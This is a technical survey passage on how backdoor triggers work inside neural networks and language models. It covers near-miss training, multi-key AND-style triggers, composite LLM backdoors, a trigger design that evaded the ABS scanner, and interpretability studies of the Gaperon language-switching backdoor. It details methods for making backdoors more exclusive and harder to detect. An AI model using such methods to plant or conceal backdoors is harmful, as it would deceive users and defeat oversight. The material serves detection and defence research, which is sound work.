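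Without training on near-miss examples, cross-trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 10%. We would expect this if any trigger worked on any image, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. Clean accuracy and attack success rate were the same as with the training, so these two usual tests could not distinguish a backdoor that required each image's own trigger from one that accepted any generated trigger.

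Near-miss training works only if the near-miss differs from the real trigger in a way the network can detect. When Nguyen and Tran removed the part of the training that kept the triggers different from one another, the second network produced the same pattern for every image. The classifier was then trained to give both the correct label and the target label to the same input. Training failed, and accuracy stayed at about 10% on all three tests.

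### Wrong warps

Near-misses can also change which feature the network learns. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) introduced the image-warping attack that Tajalli and colleagues later tested. Nguyen and Tran found that networks trained in the ordinary way achieved high clean accuracy and attack success by relying on small pixel-level artifacts left by the warping, without learning the warp itself.

In one warping-based attack, a "noise mode" gave some training images a different warp but kept their correct labels. These other warps probably left artifacts similar to those of the attacker's warp, so the artifacts no longer predicted the target label. The network had to learn the shape of the attacker's warp instead.

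On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had a clean accuracy of 94.15% and an attack success rate of 99.55%. It correctly classified 93.55% of images with the wrong warp, 0.6 percentage points below its clean accuracy. If false activations caused all of that difference, the backdoor fired on about 0.7% of wrongly warped images. The same calculation gives about 7.6% for triggers from other images in the earlier attack. Both rates may be too high, because a warp or an added pattern can also make the object harder to recognise.

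### Drawing the boundary of a topic

Some triggers have no exact form, so near-misses help define what counts as the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes language models built to test detection methods, including one with a backdoor that responds to prompts about classical music. Its 2,375 training examples include 500 triggered prompts and 252 near-misses, which pair prompts about other kinds of music and other artists with normal answers. Without the near-misses, a backdoor that responded to any music would fit the triggered prompts just as well.

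In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), every prompt starts with one of two similar-looking tags. One is the trigger, and the other is a harmless near-miss. The training data contain 10,000 prompts with the harmless tag, and copies of 500 of these with the trigger tag and the backdoor's response. Each copy's prompt differs from the original only in the tag, so the model cannot rely on the presence of a tag or on the subject of the prompt. The paper counts a backdoor as installed only if it fires on at least 90% of prompts with the trigger tag and at most 0.5% of those with the harmless one. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), the near-misses contain only one half of a trigger that combines text and an image.

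### What a narrow gate costs

Like a strict threshold, a narrow gate rejects real triggers that have been blurred, compressed or reworded. If compression darkens the trigger pixel in the earlier example to 0.7, the wide gate still outputs 0.4, but the narrow one stays shut.

Near-miss training teaches the model not to respond to just part of the trigger sentence. This makes misfires less likely when ordinary users write some of those words, but an attacker can no longer count on the trigger working if the sentence reaches the model in shortened form. The false triggered rate of Yang and colleagues measures both effects.

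Yang and colleagues tried three new sentences that kept all three key words, and the attack still succeeded on 95.70% to 95.80% of reviews. Replacing "cinema" with "theatre" would probably have stopped it, because the near-misses had trained the model not to respond to only two of the words. Near-misses make a model less likely to respond to triggers altered in the same ways, but it can still respond to triggers altered in other ways.

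The backdoor with a different trigger for each image also tolerated blur, although it rejected most triggers from other images. In one version, the target was always the class after the correct one, so the attack could succeed only if the network still recognised the object. After mild blurring, this network classified 68.37% of clean images correctly, and the attack succeeded on 66.63% of triggered ones. The backdoor must therefore have activated on nearly all the triggered images that the network could still recognise. When Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 images with WaNet's trigger on a screen and photographed them with a phone, the attack still succeeded on 96% of them.

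Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 reduced the attack success rate of the patch backdoor that Qiu and colleagues had made more exclusive from 99.98% to 90.54%. Clean accuracy fell much further, from 94.85% to 69.79%. Noise of this strength moves the 108 values of the patch by a total distance of about 0.5, far less than the largest change that could still trigger the backdoor. Without the same test on an ordinary backdoor, we cannot tell how much of the drop in attack success came from the greater exclusivity.

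Some triggers, even when undamaged, fall close to the boundary between inputs that activate the backdoor and inputs that don't. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger is a particular spatial relationship between two objects in a video. The backdoor activated on 0.47% to 3.92% of frames that did not meet this condition. In the video with the most unusual results, both the mistaken activations and the missed triggers occurred in frames very close to the boundary.

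A more specific backdoor can also be easier to lose in later training. Yang and colleagues planted backdoors using one dataset, then trained the models further on clean data from another. In one of three cases, where the models were trained on Yelp reviews and then on film reviews, the attack success rate of the three-word backdoor fell to 40.21%, while that of the ordinary sentence trigger was still 96.01%. In the other two cases, the three-word backdoor's success rates were 94.23% and 99.94%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model retains one fixed sentence more firmly than a combination of separate words.

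## How can a backdoor wait for several features at once?

A backdoor can require several features to appear together, like the three words in Yang and colleagues' attack on film reviews. A single ReLU unit can impose this condition. Let a and b be two features, each with a value of 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let the unit compute

output = max(0, a + b − 1)

| a | b | Pre-activation | Output |
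|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A unit with a bias of −1 can act as an AND gate for two features. The bias cancels either feature on its own, so the output is positive only if both are present.

Inside a network, feature values are rarely exactly 0 or 1. If an unusually clear example raises a to 1.3 while b is absent, the unit outputs 0.3. With an outgoing weight of 5, this leak adds 1.5 to the target class's score.

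One fix is to raise the threshold. The unit max(0, a + b − 1.5) outputs zero when only one feature is present, with a strength of up to 1.5. However, its output on the full trigger falls from 1 to 0.5, and it also outputs zero when both features are present with strengths of 0.75 or less.

An earlier layer can instead limit the features before the unit adds them. The expression 1 − max(0, 1 − x) leaves values up to 1 unchanged and reduces higher ones to 1, which removes the leak. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a stronger version that uses two ReLU layers:

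y = max(0, x − 1/4), then 1 − max(0, 1 − 2y)

The formula turns only values up to 1/4 into 0 and only values of at least 3/4 into 1, although the paper presents it as turning values below 1/2 into 0 and all others into 1. A value of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so a half-present feature still produces half the signal.

The margins shrink as the trigger gains keys, the features that must all be present. With two keys and a threshold of 1.5, the gate stays closed when only one key is present at up to 150% of its normal strength, and opens when both exceed 75%. With five keys and a threshold of 4.5, it stays closed when only four are present at up to 112.5%, and opens when all five exceed 90%.

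### Rare features and their correlations

If two independent features each occur in 1% of inputs, they occur together in 0.01%. In a service that handles a million queries a day, a backdoor that needs only the first feature would fire by accident 10,000 times a day, and one that needs both would fire 100 times.

Real features often occur together. If each feature occurs in a share p of inputs and their correlation is ρ, the share of inputs with both is

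p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Correlation | Inputs with both features, if each occurs in 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.25 | 0.26% |
| 1 | 1% |

If two features each appear in 1% of clean inputs, a correlation of 0.1 between them makes accidental activation about 11 times as common as it would be if they were independent. In Zhang and Pei's language models, single-word triggers misfired on about 1% of general queries and two-word triggers on 0.2–0.3%. The two-word rate would have been about 0.01% if the words had occurred independently. The observed rate matches a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3, which is plausible because Zhang and Pei chose words that often occur together. Some misfires may also have come from one word alone.

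Correlation also increases leaks through a gate that adds graded features. Suppose the clean values of a and b are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/3. If they are independent, their sum exceeds 1 on 1.7% of clean inputs. If their correlation is 0.5, the figure rises to 4.2%, because high values of a and b coincide more often.

Features are often correlated in photographs. In *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) backdoored object detectors using combinations of everyday objects as triggers. In one case, a person holding an umbrella overhead made the detector report a traffic light. For their attacks on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, they used 836 training photographs that already contained the chosen combination, about 0.7% of the collection. If a detector's users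 took similar photographs, about 7 in 1,000 would contain the trigger by accident.

### Triggers made of ordinary objects

Most of Lin and colleagues' backdoors respond to a combination of two classes that the network already recognises. In face recognition, a photograph that shows both person A and person B gets the label of person C. The backdoor works with any photographs of A and B. The network already gives A and B high scores when both are in view, so the backdoor can reuse those signals instead of learning a new pattern.

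The ordinary training data largely serve as near-miss examples here. Photographs of only A or only B carry that person's label, so a network that chose C whenever either person appeared would get these photographs wrong.

Joining two photographs leaves a visible seam, which could itself become the trigger. Lin and colleagues therefore also joined pairs of images from the same class and kept the correct label. For example, an image made from two pictures of class A is still labelled A, which teaches the network that neither the seam nor class A is enough to activate the backdoor.

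They tested the effect of these same-class pairs on CIFAR-10, with an airplane and a car as the trigger and "bird" as the target class. The attack succeeded on 80.8% of triggered images with the pairs and 98.4% without them. But the network trained without the pairs had learned the wrong trigger, since a scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers recovered a straight line resembling the seam.

| Task | Clean accuracy without backdoor | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate |
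|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 82.7% | 82.4% | 80.8% |
| Traffic signs | 94.5% | 94.0% | 85.6% |
| Faces | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.3% |
| News topics | 89.7% | 88.5% | 89.2% |

For CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is good evidence that one object alone rarely activates the backdoor. Airplanes and cars make up 20% of the test images, so if misfires on them caused the whole drop of 0.3 points, the backdoor fired on 1.5% of them. The face figures are less informative because A and B are only two of 1,283 people. If everyone appears equally often, misfires on a third of the photographs of A and B would lower overall accuracy by only 0.05 points.

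Neither figure covers an airplane next to a horse. The same-class pairs do not include such images, so the training data do not determine how the network responds to them. When Lin and colleagues joined images at random, the network labeled pairs with an airplane "airplane" most often and "bird" second most often. Airplanes paired with cars may alone explain why "bird" came second. They would make up a tenth of the pairs with an airplane, so at an 80.8% success rate the network would label about 8% of those pairs "bird".

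Lin and colleagues call the resulting rule "XOR-like" because the network gives its ordinary labels when exactly one of the two classes is present. The backdoor follows an AND rule, producing the target label only when both are present. The attack also works with larger combinations, succeeding on 85.0% of images when the trigger was three people and 83.6% when it was four.

A backdoor can still be detectable when its trigger is made of familiar objects. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) describes a later detection method and reports that it singled out "bird" as the suspicious class in a network with the airplane-and-car backdoor.

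### Does one unit carry the backdoor?

In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network to misclassify images that contained both a yellow triangle and a red square. The network classified 87.71% of clean images correctly, and the attack succeeded on 99.9% of triggered images.

Veldanda and Garg designed this backdoor to challenge ABS, a scanner that raises the output of one unit at a time to find one that can force the target class by itself. ABS did not detect the backdoor. They concluded that triggering a backdoor can require several active units, so a defender cannot assume that one unit carries it.

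The result shows that a scan based on this assumption can fail, but it does not show how the network combined the two shapes. The AND gate at the start of this section is a single unit, and raising its output far enough would force the target class even with neither feature present. A two-part trigger can therefore produce a backdoor that sits in a single unit. Veldanda and Garg could run ABS only on this one backdoor, so they had no single-shape backdoor for comparison.

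Networks can, however, compute an AND without dedicating a unit to it. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) considers a network that must detect every pair among m features. With one unit per pair, it would need about m²/2 units. If only a few features are active at a time, each unit can help detect many pairs. Each unit responds when at least two features in a random group are active, and the average response of the units whose groups contain both features a and b indicates whether both are active. The number of units then grows only slightly faster than m^(2/3). In such a network, raising one unit's activation would only slightly change the signal for any pair. The proofs cover features that are strictly 0 or 1, and do not show that training on poisoned data would lead to this arrangement.

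### Keys in different parts of a prompt

In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) split a trigger between a prompt's instruction and its input, the text the instruction applies to. In a task that sorts messages by emotion, the word "instantly" in the instruction and the word "frankly" in the input together made the model answer "joy".

The researchers trained versions of LLaMA-7B on different sets of near-miss examples, with a 10% poison rate for the fully triggered examples. The figures below are the share of test prompts on which the model gave the attacker's answer. For incomplete or misplaced keys, the figures exclude messages whose correct answer was already "joy".

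| Keys in the prompt | No near-misses | Near-misses with one key | Near-misses with one key or misplaced keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the right place | 100.00% | 99.97% | 99.93% |
| Instruction key alone | 1.86% | 2.37% | 1.42% |
| Input key alone | 99.96% | 2.61% | 1.66% |
| Both in the instruction | 95.22% | 44.25% | 1.42% |
| Both in the input | 100.00% | 22.62% | 1.74% |
| Swapped | 93.95% | 3.01% | 1.23% |

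When trained without near-misses, the model responded to "frankly" but not to "instantly". "Frankly" on its own worked almost as well in the instruction (93.83%) as in the input. As with Lelle's RFC trigger, the two words always appeared together in the poisoned examples, so one was enough to activate the backdoor.

A unit that computes max(0, w₁a + w₂b + c) shows how partial keys change this. Suppose w₁ starts at 1, and w₂ and c start at 0. The unit outputs 1 on the full trigger, but also on a alone. Examples with a alone and the correct label push w₁ and c down. Fully triggered examples then push all three parameters up by equal amounts to restore the response. When the unit stops responding to a alone, w₁ is 0.5, w₂ is 1 and c is −0.5.

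The unit now outputs 0.5 on b alone, so the data must also include examples with only b. To output 1 on the full trigger and 0 on each key alone, the unit needs weights of at least 1 and a bias of −1 or lower. The AND gate, with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 and c = −1, meets these conditions with the smallest possible weights.

A trigger with n keys has 2ⁿ − 2 partial combinations, in which at least one key is present and at least one is missing. That makes 6 combinations for three keys and 1,022 for ten. A unit that adds the keys with positive weights needs examples only of the combinations with exactly one key missing. If it stays silent on those, it also stays silent when more keys are missing, because removing a key only lowers the sum. Ten kinds of near-miss would therefore be enough for ten keys. Yang and colleagues used near-misses of this kind for their three-word trigger, with two words present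 and one missing.

The count grows faster if position matters. When each of n keys can be absent or appear in any of n parts of the prompt, there are (n + 1)ⁿ − 2 wrong arrangements with at least one key. That gives 7 for two keys and 62 for three. Huang and colleagues trained on five of the seven arrangements, and the false triggered rate was below 2% on all seven. A model without the backdoor answered "joy" to 2–3% of the same prompts, so the remaining errors may not be caused by the backdoor.

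The ratio of near-misses to fully triggered examples also matters. In another model, GPT-J-6B, the instruction key alone produced the attacker's answer on 35.11% of prompts when there were half as many near-misses of each kind as triggered examples, but on only 3.44% when the numbers were equal. In a few models with poison rates of 5% or less, adding more examples of both kinds lowered the attack success rate. Huang and colleagues suspect that these models learned the near-misses too well.

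### When one key dominates

Some trigger features produce much stronger signals than others. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built a language-model backdoor that was supposed to fire only if the prompt began with "cf" and exceeded a certain length. Their training data included short prompts with "cf" and long prompts without it, all correctly labeled. Even so, "cf" began to activate the backdoor in prompts below the length threshold.

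One explanation is that a weight grows in proportion to the signal it receives during training. Suppose that "cf" produces a signal of 2 and the length a signal of 1, and that both weights start near zero. The weight for "cf" then grows twice as fast, and its contribution, the weight times the signal, grows four times as fast. Soon "cf" supplies 80% of the unit's response, and training on the near-misses has to reverse this imbalance.

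Length also varies gradually, so the AND gate can respond partially. If b is the prompt's length divided by the threshold length, then with "cf" present (a = 1) the gate outputs max(0, 1 + b − 1) = b. A prompt at 90% of the threshold length therefore produces 90% of the response that a prompt at the threshold would.

Experiments on backdoors triggered by length alone support this account. One backdoor was supposed to activate at 64 tokens, or word pieces, but it activated on 15% of 60-token prompts and reached 100% only at 67 tokens. For another, with a threshold of 90 tokens, Wen and colleagues kept prompts at 30 to 60 tokens but changed the position numbers so that the tokens appeared twice as far apart. This raised the share of prompts on which the model gave the attacker's answer from 24.2%, about the normal frequency of that answer, to 81.7%. Tripling the spacing raised it to 100%.

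Wen and colleagues repaired the two-key backdoor by training on more near-misses close to the length threshold. The backdoor then stayed near the clean baseline on shorter prompts containing "cf" and still activated reliably on longer ones. As in the one-pixel example, the trigger condition becomes only as precise as the closest near-misses in the training data.

Huang and colleagues also saw one key dominate the other in models that take both images and text. Their keys were a red patch in the image and the word "perhaps" in the question. The patch alone almost never activated the backdoor, but at low poison rates the word alone sometimes activated it on more than 60% of inputs. They suggest that a meaningful word gives the model a stronger signal than a plain coloured square.

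In *A4O*, Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025) combined a slight warp, faint noise and mild sharpening into one trigger. They noticed that networks tended to rely on only one of the three changes, so they also trained them on images with a single change and the correct label. On CIFAR-10, the combined trigger succeeded on 99.96% of images, and accuracy on clean images was 94.72%.

Across Vu and colleagues' datasets, each change alone still succeeded on about 20–40% of images. These rates are too high for a strict AND, although Vu and colleagues take them as confirmation that the backdoor activates only when all three changes are present. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, chance could account for up to about 10%. Their tests of partial triggers also cover only single changes. Pairs are closer to the full trigger, so they are the partial triggers most likely to activate the backdoor.

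The noise may contribute little to the trigger on CIFAR-10. When Vu and colleagues trained a network on that dataset with the faint noise as its only trigger, the attack succeeded on 10.62% of images, about the rate expected by chance. If the network cannot detect the noise, the warp and the sharpening together would activate the backdoor without it. Testing that pair alone would show whether the backdoor needs all three features or only those two.

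### A true AND or a weighted sum?

When features are exactly 0 or 1, a weighted sum with the right threshold behaves identically to an AND. The two differ when features vary in strength, because a strict AND would respond only as strongly as the weaker feature. A ReLU can compute this too, because for positive features a and b, the smaller one equals a − max(0, a − b).

| a | b | Sum with threshold, max(0, a + b − 1) | Same sum, features limited to 1 | Smaller of a and b |
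|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The most revealing test doubles one feature and removes the other. If the backdoor still fires, the stronger feature has made up for the missing one, which can happen only in an unlimited sum. If the backdoor stays silent, halving both features distinguishes a limited sum from a strict AND.

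Huang and colleagues' results for misplaced keys allow a rough version of this test. In the model trained on single-key near-misses, the backdoor fired on 44% of prompts when only the input key was in the wrong part and on 23% when only the instruction key was. If the model detected misplaced keys at these rates, independently of each other, and fired only when it detected both, it should have fired on about 10% of swapped prompts (0.44 × 0.23). If it instead added the two keys' signals and compared the total with a threshold, the rate should have been close to zero, because the shortfalls from the two weakened keys add up.

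The observed rate was 3%, about the same as in a model without the backdoor. This fits the sum better than the strict AND. At a poison rate of 3%, the same calculation predicts 25% for the strict AND, and the observed rate was 9%, between the predictions for the strict AND and the sum. The assumption of independence may also be wrong, so this is suggestive evidence at most.

Direct evidence requires changing the network's internal signals. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) changed these signals in Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor. Three Latin words at the end of an English text make the model continue in French.

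The researchers used a method called activation patching. They ran the model once with the trigger and once with random noise in place of the trigger words. They then copied the output of one component from the triggered run into the noisy run and measured how much of the shift towards French returned. Many attention heads, the components that move information between words, brought the trigger signal together at the last position in the text. No single head restored more than about 3% of the shift, and the ten strongest together restored 20–25%.

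The order of the three words mattered little unless it was fully reversed. The backdoor worked on 98.9% of texts with the words in their original order, on at least 96% with four of the other five orders, and on 69.8% with the order fully reversed. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the heads first assemble each word from its pieces and then add the words' signals, since the order of the terms does not affect a sum.

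A strict AND would not depend on order either, so this result does not distinguish between the two. The patching is better evidence that the model adds many small contributions, but heads in this type of model always add their outputs to a shared signal. The kind of gate depends on how the model processes that signal next. At that stage, the last layer's feed-forward block mattered most, and patching it restored 62% of the shift. Patching in one word's signal at double strength while leaving out another's would show whether one word can substitute for another at this stage.

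Finding both features in a network's activations would not show how a backdoor waits for both. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that reading a feature from a network does not prove that later layers use it. It also reports that what small trained networks learn depends on their architecture and loss, so one backdoored model may add its keys directly, while another limits each key before adding them.

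The behavioural results favour a weighted sum in several of these backdoors. Partial keys often activate them on some inputs, a strong key can dominate a weak one, and near-misses reduce partial-key activation gradually. But these results are averages over many inputs, and a strict AND fed by unreliable detectors could produce similar ones. Yang and colleagues' examples, in which attention to the trigger words looked almost normal as soon as one was missing, fit a sharper gate. Strengthening one key inside the network while another is absent would settle the matter, but none of these studies included that test.

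## Do trigger features and clean features interfere with each other?

A backdoor and the network's main task run through the same layers, and often through the same units, so each can disturb the other. Interference is the response of a trigger-detecting unit to clean features, or the response of a unit that serves the main task to the trigger. Both kinds show up in a unit's pre-activation. Let c be the list of numbers that reach the unit when the network processes a clean input, and let τ be the change in those numbers when someone adds the trigger. With weights w and bias b, the pre-activation on the triggered input is

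z = w·c + w·τ + b

where the dot stands for a weighted sum. The clean part, w·c, varies from input to input. The trigger part, w·τ, is missing from clean inputs, so on those the unit stays at zero unless the clean part alone exceeds the threshold.

In the normal model of a ReLU unit used earlier, the clean part had a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 3 gave a false firing rate of 0.13%. If clean features raise the standard deviation to 2, the same threshold is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, and the false firing rate rises to 6.7%. A threshold of 6 would bring the rate back to 0.13%, but if the unit's input averages 6 when the trigger is present, the unit would then miss half of the triggers.

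### Overlapping directions

The extra spread comes from overlap. We can treat the trigger and each clean feature as directions in the space of the unit's inputs, and measure overlap by the cosine r of the angle between them. It is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. Suppose that clean inputs vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that one clean feature adds further variation with a standard deviation of s. If the unit's weights point along the trigger and have length 1, then

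clean spread = √(1 + r²s²)

With an s of 5, a cosine of about 0.35 is enough to double the spread.

Training can remove most of this interference by making the unit's weights perpendicular to the clean feature. The unit then no longer responds to that feature, and its response to the trigger falls only to √(1 − r²) of its former size, or 0.94 here.

| Weights | Clean spread | Mean response to the trigger | Clean inputs that fire the unit | Triggers missed |
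|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the trigger, no overlap | 1 | 6 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Along the trigger, overlap of 0.35 | 2 | 6 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Perpendicular to the clean feature, overlap of 0.35 | 1 | 5.6 | 0.13% | 0.4% |

This remedy fails when clean features point in too many directions for the weights to avoid them all, but the overlaps are then usually small. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. Doubling the spread would take about 490 independent clean features, each as strong as the one above.

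The overlap also lets the trigger affect units that detect the clean feature. If a unit's weights point along that feature, the trigger adds 0.35 times its strength to the unit's pre-activation, or about 2.1 for a trigger of strength 6.

Training a backdoored model to answer near-miss prompts normally can correct its answers without removing the underlying interference. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a backdoor triggered by prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. The training data paired related prompts with ordinary answers, but prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession still scored 6.09 standard deviations above benign prompts on the paper's activation-based measure. Prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 5.01 standard deviations above.

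### Separate units or shared units?

A backdoor may have its own units, which stay at or near zero on clean inputs. Cao and colleagues built a pathway of such units by hand, and the three groups of trigger-only units in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign detector look like a learned version of it.

Alternatively, the backdoor may use units that clean inputs often activate. Suppose a unit outputs 4 on photographs of birds and at most 1 on other photographs, and the network chooses the label "bird" whenever the output exceeds 3. If the trigger adds 4 to this output, every triggered photograph gets the label "bird". Clean photographs of birds also activate the unit, but the backdoor doesn't change any clean label.

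Pruning, which deletes the units that clean inputs activate least, can help tell these arrangements apart. It should remove a backdoor that depends on dormant units and leave one that depends on busy units. Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Temporal Poisoning* on spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in pulses over a series of time steps. Each unit adds incoming signals to a running total, part of which may leak away at every step, and sends a pulse when the total crosses a threshold.

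The trigger changes only the timing of the input. The data come from cameras that record each change in a pixel's brightness as a separate event, and the most effective trigger in most of the tests puts all of a recording's events into one of 16 time steps. Timing can determine whether a unit fires. Suppose a unit loses half its total at each step and has a threshold of 1. An input of 0.3 at every step never raises the total above 0.6, so the unit stays silent. If the same 16 inputs arrive together, they add 4.8 at once and the unit fires.

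The researchers used clean-label poisoning, altering only recordings that already belonged to the target class and leaving their labels unchanged. In a convolutional network for handwritten digits, the attack succeeded on 100% of triggered recordings, and clean accuracy was 99%, the same as without the backdoor.

Riaño and colleagues then ranked the units in the last spiking layer before the output by how often they fired on 2,000 clean recordings. They deleted the least active units first and stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by 4 percentage points. In three of six networks, the attack success rate did not change. In the other three it fell by 12, 25 and 28 points, but the standard errors were 11, 14 and 27 points, so these drops may be due to chance.

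They conclude that the networks learned the trigger with the same units that clean inputs use. The result is evidence against a backdoor that depends on dormant units in that layer. It doesn't show that the remaining units contribute to the main task, because a unit can fire often on clean inputs without affecting the label. Deleting the units that respond most to the trigger and measuring the loss of clean accuracy would test the claim directly.

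Their explanation for the sharing, that clean-label poison never touches the weights directly, is also incomplete. Ordinary poisoning also changes the weights only through training, yet Liu and colleagues found dormant backdoor units after it. The labels may matter more, because every poisoned example in clean-label poisoning also shows a genuine member of the target class. The units that detect that class are therefore active whenever the trigger is present, and training can strengthen the trigger's connections to them.

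### One language-switching backdoor, three methods

The most detailed evidence on sharing comes from Gaperon-8B, the model that a Latin trigger switches to French, and its sister models Gaperon-1B and Gaperon-24B. These English-French models also have a second trigger, which makes them continue in German. The same five researchers examined these backdoors in three 2026 papers: *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues), *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues), and the study by Kulumba and colleagues described in the previous section. The model names give sizes in billions of parameters, and the 8B model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

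| Study | Models | Method | Layers of the main result in the 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasnier and colleagues | 1B, 8B, 24B | Copying the outputs of attention heads between runs | 27 and 30 |
| Kulumba and colleagues | 8B | Copying signals between runs, plus probes for language | 17 to 26 |
| Antoun and colleagues | 1B, 8B | Removing or adding features found by sparse autoencoders | 15 |

**Shared heads.** Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching to look for the attention heads that matter most to the trigger. They copied each head's average output from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake trigger of the same length, and measured how much this raised the probability of the first token of a French or German continuation.

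Repeating the procedure without triggers, by copying activations from runs on French or German text into runs on English text, identified the heads that carry language in ordinary text. The ten most important trigger heads and the ten most important language heads shared three to six heads, depending on the model and language. In the 8B model, the two sets shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random sets of ten from the model's 1,024 heads would share only 0.1 on average.

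The same language heads also mattered for Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no trigger, so the backdoor did not create them. But a shared head need not do exactly the same job on triggered text as on natural text. For French in the 8B model, the most strongly shared head's average outputs on the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.37. Disabling the shared heads made the models much worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, but had little effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave those models other ways to process French.

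**Language probes miss the trigger's signal.** Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger's signal through the 8B model. The attention heads that gather the trigger at the last position in the text are in layers 3 to 7. Disrupting that position at any later layer removed nearly all of the shift towards French, so the signal must pass through it.

At each layer, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to distinguish French from English. The probes classified natural French correctly at every layer. They classified triggered text as English from layer 17 to layer 26, although the signal for French was still present, and as French again at the last layer.

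The experiment shows that a probe can work well on natural French and still miss the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues go further and interpret this as a signal travelling in a subspace perpendicular to the natural French direction. But in their own check, the direction from English to French was consistent across sentence pairs only in layers 0 to 5, so the later layers have no stable French direction for the signal to be perpendicular to. They also trained the probes on only 30 sentence pairs in a 4,096-dimensional space, where many different directions would separate French from English.

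The same study measured interference directly by putting the trigger's nine tokens in random order and testing how strongly the model preferred French over English, calculated as a difference between average word scores. The median was −0.7 on clean text, −0.5 with the scrambled trigger and +5.5 with the real one, so the scrambled tokens produced about 3% of the full shift. In the first layer, the probe gave text with the scrambled trigger about a 50% probability of being French, perhaps because pieces of Latin words resemble French, but this probability fell below 10% by layer 4.

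A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers can then remove a feature, or add it when the model processes text that wouldn't normally activate it. Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders at several points in the models and looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but inactive on translation requests and ordinary text.

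The strongest French result came from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, at layer 15 of the 8B model. Removing the selected features reduced the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%. Adding a single feature to prompts without the trigger produced French 89% of the time. Removing features from the same layer reduced German continuations from 92% to 0%, but adding a single feature never produced German. The training data contained far less German than French, which may explain the difference.

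The best trigger-detecting feature in that French run was active on essentially all of the 5,000 triggered prompts, with a precision of 99.8%. That implies about ten false activations in roughly 100 million tokens of comparison text. This is very little interference, but the autoencoder sets weak responses to zero, so the model's own activations may contain more.

Features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. At the same layer, some features in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks detected the trigger perfectly, but removing such features lowered the rate of switching by at most 4 percentage points.

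These findings mostly describe different stages of one process, so they need not conflict. The trigger words combine in the early layers, the resulting signal passes through the middle layers in a form that language probes don't detect, and the attention heads that the backdoor shares with ordinary French act near the end. A backdoor can therefore have its own trigger detector while sharing its output stage with normal processing.

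Results from autoencoders trained without any triggered text fit this account. At layer 15, passing the activations through two of them reduced the rate of triggered French to 16% and of triggered German to 0%, perhaps because the features of ordinary text could not represent the trigger's signal. At layer 26, the backdoor still worked after the same step in 75% of French cases and 92% of German ones, and removing features then lowered both rates to 39%. This evidence is only suggestive, because some autoencoders trained on triggered text also destroyed the signal at layer 15.

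The studies disagree about the late attention heads. Lasnier and colleagues found that individual heads in layers 27 and 30 helped to produce French. The only component Kulumba and colleagues found in layers 8 to 30 that did so was the attention block in layer 17, and its effect varied widely between prompts. Differences in method may explain the disagreement. Kulumba and colleagues copied the output of a whole attention block, in which the effects of different heads can cancel out, and they scored a fixed set of French and English words instead of the actual continuation. Applying both measurements to the same heads would settle the question.

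The backdoor's pathway is not strictly silent on clean inputs, because ordinary French text activates the same output heads. This doesn't reduce accuracy, since French is the correct output language for that text. On English text, the backdoor stays silent only if the early layers don't produce the signal that activates these heads unless the trigger is present.

### When the trigger disrupts other tasks

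A trigger can interfere severely with clean tasks. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) backdoored four language models to misjudge film reviews that contained a trigger word, such as "Trump". They then adapted each model to unrelated tasks, as a user who downloaded it might, by training a new output layer on clean data and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

One of these tasks was to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. A backdoored BERT model labelled 6.09% of clean entries "animal". After the researchers replaced the first word of each entry with the trigger, it labelled 99.88% of them "animal".

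The formula for interference shows how one word can outweigh the rest of a text. If the new output layer has weights vⱼ for category j, that category's score on a triggered entry is vⱼ·c + vⱼ·τ, plus a constant. When the trigger changes the model's representation by a large and nearly constant τ, the second term is almost the same for every entry. The model then picks the category with the largest vⱼ·τ, whatever the entry is about. The output layer was trained without the trigger, so training did not reduce the effect of τ on the scores.

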